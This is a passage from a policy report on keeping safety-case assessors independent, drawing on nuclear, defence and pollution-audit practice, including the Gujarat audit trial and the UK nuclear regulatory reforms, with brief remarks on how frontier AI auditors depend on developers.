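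The framework treats independence partly as a skill. Its behavioural competences include resisting inappropriate influence and recognising when one's independence is being compromised. But according to the framework, buyers do not usually specify behavioural competences when they hire an assessor. DE&S does better by asking in its model contract for integrity and the behaviour needed to stay independent, though it is hard to see how a bidder would prove either on paper.

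A team can relieve some of this tension. The code says that one person is unlikely to be competent to assess a complex system alone, and that the team needs adequate competence as a whole. A team could therefore combine an industry veteran with a software specialist and a human-factors expert who have never worked in that industry. The veteran would know where such systems usually fail, and the others would be more willing to ask why the industry does things as it does. The code applies its independence requirement to every member, including subcontractors, so the veteran still can't come from the project.

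The buyer needs some competence too. The framework advises buyers who cannot judge an assessor's qualifications to get help from a safety adviser, but they must then be able to choose the adviser.

Assessors from outside the organisation also get less information. They see what the contract provides, while a reviewer down the corridor hears that a test went badly before anyone writes it up. DE&S warns that auditors have a right of access to other companies only if their contract specifies it, and that confidentiality and security can cause difficulties. Suppliers may withhold details of a component for commercial reasons or because of trade restrictions. Under the procurement guidance, the parties should settle these matters before they sign, for example by putting the assessor on the distribution list for project documents. Outside reviewers of AI systems have the same problem with access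 to models and internal records.

Outsiders may also get less informal help if the engineers regard them as opponents. Froome thought co-operation essential, because without it the work slows down and the assessor may be unable to endorse the case. The code warns against a "bad news only" culture as well as a "good news only" one. An assessor who fills a report with minor faults to look independent makes the important faults harder to find.

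Neither tension has a general solution. ONR accepts that nuclear companies will arrange advice and independent challenge differently, but expects each to show how it concluded that its approach is appropriate. This is realistic, though it means the organisation under review makes the first judgement about whether its reviewers are independent.

### Whether reviewers should join early

Involving the assessor early has clear advantages. The ISA Working Group says that an assessor's questions can help a project focus its safety planning, and that general guidance is especially useful in the early stages. Froome noted that while a project is still writing its requirements, the assessor can check that the contract calls for the evidence the safety case will need later. If nobody has paid for failure data on a critical valve, a reviewer who arrives at the end can only report that the data do not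 exist. By then a redesign may cost so much that the duty holder can argue it isn't reasonably practicable.

An assessor who is involved early can also watch people identify hazards and notice what the minutes leave out. The minutes may list twenty hazards but not record that an engineer raised another and her manager laughed at it.

But the risks described above all grow with time on the project. An assessor who joins early gives more advice, reads more drafts and builds closer relationships. By the final review, they may be reading a case that they have partly shaped through years of comments, even if they wrote none of it.

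The guidance is based on professional experience and does not compare projects whose assessors joined early with those whose assessors joined late. DE&S says that correcting the results of an inadequate safety audit costs far more than the audit saved, but gives no figures. The case for early engagement still seems stronger, because projects can limit the damage to an early reviewer's independence, but a late reviewer cannot recover evidence that nobody collected. The early assessor should ask questions, identify missing evidence and observe meetings, but leave the choice of remedy to the project. For a system that could do great harm, a second assessor who has seen none of the drafts should read the final case. This costs more, and any objections will come late, but the second assessor is there largely to raise them.

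### A checklist

Anyone who needs to decide whether an assessor is independent can ask for written answers to these questions:

- Does any member of the assessment team, including subcontractors, appear among the authors or checkers of the safety case or the analyses behind it?
- Who is the most junior manager with authority over both the assessor and the project?
- Would the assessor's appraisal or promotion suffer if the project missed its date?
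- Who decided what to exclude from the assessment, and did the assessor object?
- Does the contract give the assessor timely access to suppliers' documents, tests and safety meetings?
- What advice has the assessor given, and would it apply to any similar project?
- Does the safety case rely on text or analysis that the assessor supplied?
- Which drafts has the assessor commented on, and did they "accept" them or "not object"?
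- How long has the assessor worked on this project, and who will take over?
- Did the assessor record a conclusion before hearing what any committee had decided?
- Can the assessor take a concern above the project manager without a penalty?
- What similar systems has the team assessed or worked on, and who was competent to judge that experience?

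## Who pays the assessor, and what counts as a financial interest

An assessor can answer every question on that checklist well and still depend on the duty holder for next year's income. Assessors have a financial interest if approving the safety case would leave them any better or worse off a few years later than rejecting it, even if the difference comes from work they have not yet won.

The importance of a financial interest depends partly on the assessor's other income. A £50,000 contract is a tiny part of an international engineering firm's revenue, but it may be half a year's income for a consultant who works alone. An assessor can also have a financial interest in rejecting a system. An assessor with shares in a rival manufacturer gains if the system fails its review, and so does a consultancy that hopes to sell the repairs. Duty holders will usually complain about an assessor who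 profits from rejection, but the people an unsafe system would harm seldom find out that an assessor profits from approval.

### Kinds of interest

Most financial interests take one of these forms:

- Shares or options in the company under review, which approval may make more valuable.
- A contingent fee, which the assessor earns only by approving the case, or which is larger if they do.
- Hope of repeat work from a satisfied client.
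- Consultancy that the assessor's firm sells to the same client alongside the review.
- Gifts in kind, such as free computing credits, which the giver can stop providing.
- Past or expected employment. A former employee may still own share options, and someone who hopes to join the company next year has a reason not to annoy it.

A flat fee doesn't depend on the verdict, but the assessor can still have other financial interests in the outcome. Suppose a decorator pays a retired roofer £20 to inspect her ladder, whether or not he passes it. If he hopes to inspect her ladders every week this summer, he still has a financial reason to pass this one, because failing it could lose him that work. A flat fee also lets the assessor keep whatever they don't spend on the assessment, so a low fee encourages a quick review.

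The hope of repeat work seems to have affected QinetiQ's review of Nimrod. *Challenges for MoD ISAs* (David, 2012), a presentation on the ministry's safety auditors, cites the body of Haddon-Cave's report as evidence that QinetiQ was anxious to stay on good terms with the project team and not lose business.

An assessor who knows the system will miss less, but it can get that knowledge through access to documents and staff, without a consultancy contract that it would want to keep. Accountants have long cited the value of such knowledge to defend selling consultancy to the companies they audit. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes their argument that a firm with deep consulting ties to a client is better equipped to handle its complicated accounts.

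Gifts in kind are easy to overlook because no money changes hands. In medicine, drug companies try to influence doctors with free samples, meals and travel. Testing a large AI model takes a lot of computing power, so free credits can be worth more to a small research group than a fee. Access to models can influence assessors in a similar way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that assessors may soften their findings because they need the developer's co-operation to examine its next model. An organisation whose work consists of examining such models could lose most of its income if it lost access.

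### When candour pays

A simple condition shows why repeat work can matter more than the fee. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose an assessor has found a serious fault and is deciding whether to report it. If she keeps quiet, there is a chance *d* that somebody later traces the missed fault to her, and she then suffers a loss *L* from lawsuits and a damaged reputation. If she reports it, her chance of keeping the client falls by *a*, and the client's future business is worth *V*. Leaving conscience aside, candour pays when

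*d* × *L* > *a* × *V*

If *d* = 0.05, *L* = £5 million, *a* = 0.3 and *V* = £2 million, silence costs the assessor an average of £250,000 and candour an average of £600,000, so she is £350,000 better off keeping quiet. If somebody other than the client chose who did the next assessment, and her report had no effect on whether she got the work, *a* would fall to 0 while *V* stayed the same. Candour would then cost her nothing, while silence would still cost her an average of £250,000.

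The condition leaves out the assessor's fee for the current review because she receives a flat fee whatever she concludes. If the fee were payable only on approval, it would be an extra cost of candour on the right-hand side of the condition.

With the original numbers, candour would start to pay if *d* rose above 0.12 or *L* rose above £12 million. Raising *L* has a limit, because a firm with £3 million in assets cannot lose £12 million. *d* is probably low for safety cases, because many faults never cause an accident and others take decades to do so. The Nimrod flew with permanent refuelling equipment for about 17 years before XV230 caught fire, so an assessor who had missed the hazard at the start might have retired long before anyone checked her work.

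The value of *a* depends on who the client is. According to David's presentation, the Ministry of Defence had ended contracts with auditors it did not see as challenging enough. With a buyer like that, *a* is negative because a critical report improves the assessor's chance of more work. The assessor then benefits financially from candour even if nobody ever traces a missed fault. The ministry has good reason to behave this way because it is a buyer, while a company that commissions a review of its own product has much less reason to.

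### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on changing who pays comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the air and water, and sent a report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for false reports, and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

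Nobody trusted the pollution audit reports described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Auditors and plants both told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $200 to $300. This was well below the cost of taking the samples, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

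With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a randomised trial in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and put about half of them into a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of 24,000 that plants in the old system reported paying.
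- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-measurements. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare the honesty of the two sets of reports.

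Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 93% of plants as compliant, but 59% of the re-measurements were over the limit. The auditors also put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-measurements. They seem to have invented figures that would pass without attracting attention.

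The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. For airborne particles, though, 39% of the auditors' readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the re-measurements. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, unless a reading was far over the limit, so honest reports changed behaviour only at plants that expected the regulator to act on them.

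The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the source of the money. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, but the researchers had not randomised its timing, and something else might have changed that year. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Even if a pool pays, a plant that still chooses its auditor can pick a lenient one, and auditors who earn more can just keep the extra money if nobody checks their work.

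### Bias the assessor does not notice

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues think that most compromised professionals go on sincerely believing in their own objectivity while pressure to favour the client gradually builds up. They call this "moral seduction". The incentive condition instead assumes an assessor who knows about the fault and weighs up whether to mention it, like an auditor who knows he is inventing a reading. If moral seduction is the usual case, heavier penalties will do little, because they deter only people who realise they are doing something wrong.

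Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested the idea in three experiments. In one, they gave 139 auditors from a Big Four firm five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. They told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Nine auditors withdrew their answers. Among the rest, those told they were hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those told they were hired by the investor.

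The difference is modest and only just statistically significant. But the auditors had no real client to please. They also had unusual reasons to be careful. They had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and they had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

Another experiment varied how agents were paid. The researchers recruited 112 volunteers and divided them into buyers and sellers of an imaginary company, each with an agent. Some agents got a fixed $9, some earned more if their client struck a better deal, and some could receive up to $10 afterwards, at the client's discretion. Each agent then gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, with a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of a figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

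The professors had valued the company at $14 million. On average, sellers' agents privately valued it at $17.6 million and buyers' agents at $9.8 million, even though they would have earned more by being accurate. The method of payment made no significant difference. Agents on a flat fee were biased too, although they gained nothing from helping their clients. The agents also underestimated their bias. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by an average of $0.13 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

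The experiment could easily have missed a real effect of payment, because it had only 56 agents spread over six combinations of role and payment. Payment did influence what agents told their clients. Only 17% of those hoping for a reward endorsed the client's valuation without changes, against about half of the others. But two-thirds of the changes they suggested would have made the valuation more extreme, so the changes are weak evidence of independence. A long list of comments from an assessor is similarly weak evidence that they are willing to disagree.

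The agents were also advocates for one side, whereas an assessor has to judge, so the experiment with professional auditors is a better guide to how an assessor would behave. The agents more closely resemble an assessor who has spent months advising a project before reviewing its safety case. In the remaining experiment, every agent received a flat fee and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. Agents who never met their client were still biased. They appeared somewhat less biased than the rest, but the difference could have been due to chance.

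The accounting profession has not accepted the argument. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* quotes the professional code of American accountants, according to which auditors face pressure but can still be independent enough for readers to rely on them. Mark Nelson, an accounting researcher, argued that people should trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Nelson's request for data was reasonable in 2006, but the 2010 experiments and the Gujarat trial have since made it harder to defend letting the client choose and pay the auditor.

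### How far the results carry over

The market for carbon offsets is similar. Developers of projects such as forest protection hire auditors to confirm how much carbon the projects save, then sell credits based on the result. Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, write that more than 80% of issued credits might not reflect real reductions in emissions. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) describes Giles and Coglianese's study of 95 projects that earlier research had already found to significantly overstate their benefits. Giles blames the system more than the auditors. She told Mongabay (*Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds*, 2025) that an unfavourable finding could be fatal for an auditor.

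According to reddmonitor (2025), in *Caveat emptor*, the auditors' trade body replied that the study relied on "oversimplified assumptions, limited evidence" and a misunderstanding of what auditors do. The criticism of the evidence is fair. The study sampled only bad projects that got through, so it cannot show how many bad projects auditors stopped. It also had no comparison group whose auditors were paid by a different party. The offset findings are consistent with the Gujarat results but do not replicate them.

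A second team can re-measure the smoke from a chimney within a fortnight, but two competent assessors may honestly disagree about whether the argument in a safety case is sound. This makes it hard to pay assessors for accuracy. It also leaves more room for unconscious bias, because no later measurement will contradict a generous judgement. Reviewing a safety case also takes far longer than a day's sampling. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, an assignment should last more than a year.

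Random assignment needs a reasonably large pool of assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist groups assessing frontier AI employ only a few hundred people in total, many of whom concentrate on one type of risk, so random assignment could easily give an argument about computer security to an expert on biological weapons.

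Experienced safety engineers with reputations to protect may also be far more honest to begin with than the auditors in Gujarat, who were selling reports for less than the cost of an honest audit. If so, changing who pays the engineers would achieve less. The direction of the result probably carries over, but the 80% figure is not a reliable forecast for nuclear power or AI.

### What each remedy costs

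The remedies below affect different parts of the problem, and several of them work poorly alone.

| Remedy | How it helps | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding buffer | An intermediary takes the duty holder's money and hires the assessor | The intermediary may want to keep the duty holder's business | Overheads and some delay |
| Central pool | Many duty holders pay in, and the pool pays assessors at a set rate | Duty holders can shop around if they still choose the assessor | Collecting the money and setting adequate fees |
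| Random assignment | No duty holder can pick a lenient assessor | Bribes, job offers and honest bias | Some assessors will know less about the system |
| Re-checks | A second team is more likely to expose a missed fault | Mistakes both teams would make | Paying twice for some work, and sharing secrets more widely |
| Rotation | One client is worth less to any assessor | The wish to please the next client | Each newcomer has to learn the system |
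| Cooling-off period | The assessor cannot move straight to a job with the duty holder, or the reverse | Jobs after the period ends | Fewer available experts, some of whom will want compensation |
| Disclosure | Readers learn about the interest | The interest itself | Little money, but possibly false reassurance |
| Refusal of payment | The assessor takes nothing from the duty holder | Donors' interests and gifts in kind | Fewer reviews, unless donors or taxpayers fund them |

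Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reforms cost a total of about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cleaning up, and produced benefits worth about $7,300. A second review of a reactor's safety case would cost far more, but so would the accident it might prevent. It makes sense to re-check only the parts of a case that the conclusion most depends on, and to have someone other than the original assessor choose them.

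Rotating auditors has a disappointing record. Gujarat already limited auditors to three consecutive years at a plant, but they still falsified reports, because the plant chose the replacement and an auditor with a reputation for leniency could always find another client. After a series of American accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required rotation every five years, but as Moore, Tetlock and colleagues point out, only for the partner leading the audit. The same firm could keep the client indefinitely. Rotation would do more if the assessor's whole firm had to leave and the duty holder did not choose the next one.

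Disclosure is popular because it costs little and disrupts nobody's business. In June 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed to ban auditors from selling several kinds of consultancy to their clients. Accounting firms lobbied hard against the ban, and the commission settled for making companies disclose what they paid their auditors for each kind of work. The disclosure rule did not prevent the scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, but this is rather weak evidence against disclosure, since Enron collapsed in late 2001, not long after the rule began.

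Disclosure could also fail even when everyone complies. According to a summary on Management And Accounting Web, a 2002 article by Bazerman and two colleagues argued that investors cannot work out how far to discount a conflicted auditor's opinion, and that disclosing a conflict may even make the auditor more biased. A reader of a safety case has the same difficulty. If the assessor has declared £40,000 of free computing credits, it is unclear which conclusions to trust less. Disclosure is still worth having, mainly because it lets a buyer choose another assessor before the work starts.

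Cooling-off periods can help with the problem of future employment, which no method of paying for the review can solve. Brundage and colleagues recommend them for moves between industry and assessment in both directions. In a small field, they could deter people from becoming assessors. An engineer who expects to wait two years before returning to industry may never leave it. Shorter periods for junior staff, and longer ones for whoever signs the verdict, would reduce this deterrent.

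For a system that could kill many people, the best combination seems to be paying assessors from a central pool, assigning them from a list of qualified assessors, and re-checking some of their work. The assignment could be random among those who know the technology. A duty holder could object to an assessor from a competitor, but should have to give the reason to whoever runs the pool. Where this would cost too much, a client could at least sign a flat-fee contract for several reviews and give up the right to cancel it because of an unwelcome finding. The assessor would then have little to fear from reporting such a finding until the contract came up for renewal.

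### The objection that someone must always pay

An assessor has a financial interest in the verdict only if the verdict affects what they receive. People often object that no assessor can be free of financial interest because every assessor gets money from somewhere, but being paid does not by itself create an interest in the verdict. The duty holder can pay the whole bill without giving the assessor such an interest, provided that it cannot choose the assessor, change the fee or take away future work.

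Gujarat now does something close to this. J-PAL, the research network to which the trial's researchers belong, reports in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that the regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price, and software picks the auditor, so neither the auditor nor the regulator has any say. The statewide scheme shows that the arrangement is workable, but J-PAL gives no figures for the accuracy of audits since then, so the case study doesn't show whether the scheme has kept auditors honest.

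A stronger version of the objection is that whoever controls the money will also have interests. According to Reddmonitor's article, Verra, the carbon registry that oversees auditors, charges fees that depend on how many credits developers claim. An industry body that runs a levy might favour assessors who cause its members little trouble. A government that wants a new reactor or a successful AI industry could pressure an assessor it funds directly.

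Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention as a source of payment for assessors, because insurers lose money if an assessor underestimates a risk. This is a good reason to involve them, but an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so it has little financial reason to care whether an accident would cost ten times that limit or a thousand times. It also earns no premium from a system it refuses to cover. Brundage and colleagues compared insurers with levies and pools run by regulators, but recommended no particular model for AI because there was too little evidence.

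Moore, Tetlock and colleagues accept that removing every conflict of interest would be prohibitively expensive. The managers of a pool of assessors will always have some interest, but they need not have power over individual verdicts. They can set fees and qualifications in advance, let a lottery or a separate panel assign the assessor, and publish their reasons whenever they remove someone from the list.

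## How the UK nuclear industry reviews safety cases

In British nuclear power, the licensee chooses and pays almost everyone who reviews its safety case. The industry relies on several reviews in succession, and has no central pool of assessors or lottery to assign them. ONR carries out the last review, and the licensee can neither choose nor dismiss ONR.

### The licence conditions

Every nuclear site licence carries 36 standard conditions, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), an article from a set of barristers. Four of them form the legal basis for reviewing safety cases. Two guides for inspectors, ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023) and ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), summarise what they require:

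- Condition 13 makes the licensee set up a nuclear safety committee and refer safety matters to it for advice. At least one member who is independent of the licensee's operation must attend every meeting.
- Condition 14 requires adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases.
- Condition 15 requires the licensee to review and reassess its safety cases periodically and systematically.
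- Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The case has to identify the limits within which staff must run the plant, known as operating rules.

Condition 14 lets the licensee decide who assesses the safety case, provided ONR finds the arrangements adequate. None of these conditions requires the assessor to be a third party.

Condition 36 gives reviewers some protection by requiring the licensee to keep enough staff and money to run the site safely. ONR counts the people who provide independent challenge among those staff. The licensee must also control any reorganisation that could affect safety. A board that wanted to halve its review department would therefore have to justify the cut on safety grounds, which makes it harder to quietly remove reviewers who raise objections.

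### One safety case from start to finish

Suppose a power station wants a new controller for a pump that cools the reactor after shutdown. The project team first decides what the safety case has to show, which documents it will need and who will review them. It also classifies the change by how much harm a mistake could do, because only the more serious changes go through every later stage. If the team wrongly calls the controller a minor replacement, the safety committee and ONR may never see the case. Someone outside the project should therefore confirm the classification.

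The licensee's engineers or consultants then write the case. Condition 12 allows only suitably qualified and experienced people to do work that may affect safety, and ONR applies this to reviewers as well as authors. A colleague of the authors checks the calculations, for example those showing that the pump delivers enough water at its lowest speed.

The case then goes to independent peer review, also called independent nuclear safety assessment (INSA). The reviewers can only advise, and they may work for the licensee or one of its contractors. ONR expects people who provide independent challenge to report to someone who is not responsible for delivering the project. It accepts that they may have other duties, so a reviewer could also be designing another part of the station.

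The nuclear safety committee considers the case next. It also only advises, and the licensee's managers decide whether to go ahead. ONR looks for a board with non-executive directors who can commission their own independent advice, and wants the board to track each action arising from independent challenge until it is complete.

For a serious change, the licensee must then wait for ONR's permission. Inspectors can ask questions, request more analysis or refuse.

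A safety case remains in use after the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has agreed to it. For example, the case may assume that an operator can start a pump by hand within ten minutes. The licensee then has to write a procedure for this, train the operators and time them. In its 2022 guide, ONR told inspectors to check that the licensee could track each such requirement from the safety case to the plant. Licence Condition 15 also requires the case to be reviewed periodically, usually every ten years. By then the pump will have aged, and the engineers who wrote the case may have left.

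| Stage | Who does the work | Who employs or pays them | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy and authorship | The licensee's engineers or consultants | The licensee | Propose the change |
| Checking | Colleagues of the authors | The licensee, directly or through the consultancy | Correct mistakes before issue |
| Independent peer review | Staff or contractors from outside the project | The licensee | Advise |
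| Nuclear safety committee | People the licensee appoints, including at least one independent member | Normally the licensee | Advise |
| ONR's assessment | ONR's inspectors, sometimes with outside specialists | ONR, which charges the licensee | Withhold permission |

The committee's independent member is the closest to a third-party reviewer before the safety case leaves the company. But the licensee appoints that member too, so a member who wants to be reappointed has a financial interest in staying on good terms with the licensee.

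### When a reviewer objects

A peer reviewer who thinks the pump case is inadequate will normally raise it with the authors first. If they disagree, the reviewer needs somebody more senior to turn to. Many licensees have an internal regulation function, a department that oversees safety across the company, and ONR ordinarily expects one or something similar. ONR wants this department to be able to act wherever the department sees fit, take concerns to the top of the organisation and advise managers to stop an activity, though it does not need the power to stop the activity itself.

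The safety committee has more leverage than a peer reviewer, because condition 13 requires the licensee to tell ONR if it intends to reject the committee's advice, and to give reasons. A peer reviewer's objection reaches ONR by this route only if the committee adopts it. The committee should therefore see the reviewer's full comments, rather than a summary by the project team.

If ONR objects, the licensee can revise the case, contest the objection or withdraw. There has been no equivalent procedure for disagreements between regulators. Each regulator can hold up a project, and nobody has had the authority to decide between them.

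### What ONR looks at, and who pays for it

ONR samples both safety cases and the licensee's arrangements for producing them. Before inspecting the arrangements, ONR asks inspectors to talk to the specialists who assessed the licensee's earlier submissions about its history, and to consider persistent shortcomings when deciding what to examine. Once ONR has approved an arrangement, the licensee cannot change it without ONR's approval.

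ONR also says that confidence in a licensee's internal challenge helps it target its own resources. This is sensible, but it means that the reviews are not fully separate, because ONR will look less often at cases passed by peer reviewers it trusts. Lenient reviewers who look competent could therefore reduce outside scrutiny of their employer until ONR happens to sample one of their worse decisions.

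ONR recovers most of its costs by charging the companies it regulates, so a licensee pays for the inspectors who may refuse it permission. ONR still has little financial interest in approval, because the licensee can neither replace it nor reduce the charges. ONR would lose income if the whole industry shrank, but that is unlikely to influence an inspector assessing a pump. A likelier problem is that ONR has less reason to keep a review short when the licensee is paying for it. The government has proposed changes to how ONR charges, and ONR supports them, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026).

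### The international requirement

*Safety Assessment for Facilities and Activities*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety standard usually known as GSR Part 4, covers independent verification. As ONR summarised it in 2022, the operator must assess the safety of its plant, document the result, have the assessment independently verified, and submit it to the regulator when licensing requires. The regulator's review therefore doesn't replace independent verification.

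The IAEA makes the operator responsible for arranging the verification but does not require a third party to do it. The Western European Nuclear Regulators Association, which compares national practice with the IAEA's standards, asks for a "suitably qualified independent review function" and says that independent assessors must not assess their own work. British peer review seems to satisfy both bodies, even when the reviewer is an employee. The strict requirement goes well beyond the international standard.

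### The charge that regulation is costly and overcautious

In 2025 the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, asked a taskforce to review civil and defence nuclear regulation. John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the Office of Fair Trading, led it. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and described regulation as central to the problem. He also said the sector had an excellent safety record and that he did not intend to weaken it.

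Fingleton's argument is mainly about incentives. The public blames regulators for accidents but seldom blames them when power stations are not built. Licensees fear that a disagreement with ONR will delay them, so they add precautions and pages to get a safety case accepted first time. Many face little competition and have weak financial reasons to resist these additions. Each extra precaution can then become the standard expected of the next project. Fingleton thought ALARP had become a ratchet, with too much attention to "as low as" and too little to "reasonably practicable".

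One licensee told the taskforce that it had decided against building with prefabricated modules, which could have saved a lot of time and money, partly because it thought the regulator, ONR, would not like the idea. ONR said that nobody had asked it. If this is typical, some of the cost of regulation comes from guesses about what inspectors want, and ONR could reduce that cost by talking to licensees earlier.

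Fingleton also criticised the consultants who write and assess safety cases. Some licensees and regulators outsource much of this work, and he thought this had sustained a consultancy business that "thrives on complexity". A consultancy paid by the day gains financially from a longer review, whether or not the case passes. If it works for both licensees and regulators, it may gain from long documents on both sides.

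It is hard to tell how common these problems are. The taskforce left out references to the consultation responses and the evidence behind its case studies so that people could speak openly. This may have made the responses franker, but outsiders cannot check them. One of the costed examples is the removal of asbestos from an old reactor at Winfrith in Dorset. A change of regulator led to an approved work plan being withdrawn after four years, and the resulting 12-month delay cost about £8.5 million. This is good evidence that overlapping regulators waste money, but it is of little help in judging whether safety cases get too much review.

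### How many layers of review

The government's guidance on risk management describes "three lines of defence". The people who run an activity manage its risks, a second group checks that they do, and internal auditors judge how well the first two lines work. Regulators stand outside all three. Fingleton found that parts of the nuclear sector had lost track of who was supposed to do what, so several groups repeated the same technical review while other problems got too little attention.

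He wanted less duplication in both civil and defence work, but he recommended a particular division of the work only for defence. The first line would do most of the technical review. The second would check the process and assess selected high-risk areas, and the third would check that the management arrangements worked. If civil licensees divided the work the same way, the pump project's own engineers might examine nearly all the calculations, and peer reviewers might examine only those most important to cooling the reactor.

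This would save money, and it might even improve some reviews, since people read less carefully when they know two more groups will read the same pages. But it would give most of the technical work to the least independent people. It would also move the later reviewers towards the process audits that Haddon-Cave criticised after the Nimrod crash. The recommendation seems safe only if someone independent still examines the substance of the most dangerous parts. It would also help if that person, rather than the project team, chose those parts.

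Fingleton's proposal for challenge inside the regulators is more one-sided. He wanted ONR and the Environment Agency, which regulates pollution and radioactive waste in England, each to appoint someone from outside the relevant team to challenge overly conservative decisions on important projects. This could correct a real bias towards caution, but the proposal gives nobody the job of challenging decisions that are too lenient, and a licensee is unlikely to complain about those.

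### Defence nuclear regulation

The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR) oversees the reactors in the Royal Navy's submarines and the safety of nuclear weapons. It is part of the Defence Safety Authority, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence. Fingleton found that duplicated review was especially bad in defence nuclear work. Second- and third-line reviewers re-examined technical data because they had too little trust in the controls at Rolls-Royce, the technical authority for the work. DNSR had taken on a third-line role, although a regulator is supposed to stay outside the three lines. It also relied heavily on contractors, which Fingleton thought undermined its oversight.

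Fingleton recommended merging DNSR into ONR, mainly to reduce duplication and give DNSR access to ONR's specialists in subjects such as earthquakes and reactor physics. The merger would also take DNSR out of the ministry it regulates, which would narrow one of the clearest gaps between British practice and the strict requirement.

The separation would still be incomplete. Defence regulators would keep overseeing submarine reactors in service without interference from civil regulation, and could keep applying the ministry's exemptions from some laws. The Defence Secretary might also have the final say on defence cases that went to a proposed new commission. Some of these limits protect secrets shared with allies, but they leave the ministry with power over decisions about its own equipment.

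### The replies and the reforms

Much of the response was favourable. ONR (2025) welcomed the review, and its chief executive, Mike Finnerty, said ONR had worked closely with the taskforce. Tom Greatrex of the Nuclear Industry Association, quoted in The Construction Index's *Nuclear taskforce calls for regulatory reform*, said costly and bureaucratic processes had too often stood in the way of energy security. The association's members would save money from the reforms, so its support was predictable. The Environment Agency also backed the review, but warned that it would be critical to find enough nuclear experts to carry out the reforms alongside its existing work.

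In its March 2026 response, *Building our nuclear nation*, the UK government promised to implement all 47 recommendations by the end of 2027, if Parliament passed the necessary laws in time. It plans a commission to settle disputes that individual regulators cannot resolve, and has made ONR the lead regulator on significant projects in the meantime. Ministers also want safety cases to be short, practical documents that licensees own and understand, instead of ones that consultancies write "to tick boxes for regulators".

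The government cites ONR's radiation target for the public near nuclear sites, 0.02 millisieverts a year, as one example of excessive caution. The average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, about 130 times as much. The comparison shows that the target is very low, but whether meeting it wastes money depends on what each reduction costs, which the ALARP test already covers. The government asked an expert panel to advise on tolerable risk, and plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the first time.

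The reform that most affects ONR's independence is the government's plan to give it a legal duty to further the country's goals on growth, climate and national security. ONR could then weigh the benefits of nuclear power as well as its dangers, which answers Fingleton's point that regulators get no credit for good projects. But an assessor with a duty to help an industry grow has some reason to want its safety cases to pass. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which the UK has signed, calls for effective separation between nuclear regulators and bodies that promote nuclear energy. Fingleton reported worries about making ONR answer to the energy department, because that department promotes nuclear technology, but he made no recommendation. Whether the new duty does any harm will depend on its wording, especially on whether safety clearly comes first.

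ONR has already rewritten much of its guidance:

- In April 2026 it updated its licensing guidance, with more on early engagement for new power stations. ONR's *Comprehensive changes made to nuclear licensing regime guidance* (2026) calls this the fullest revision in five years.
- In June it replaced two of its guides on safety cases, including the one from 2022, with a single guide called TAG-001. According to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the aim was to return safety cases to being documents that licensees use to run their plants.
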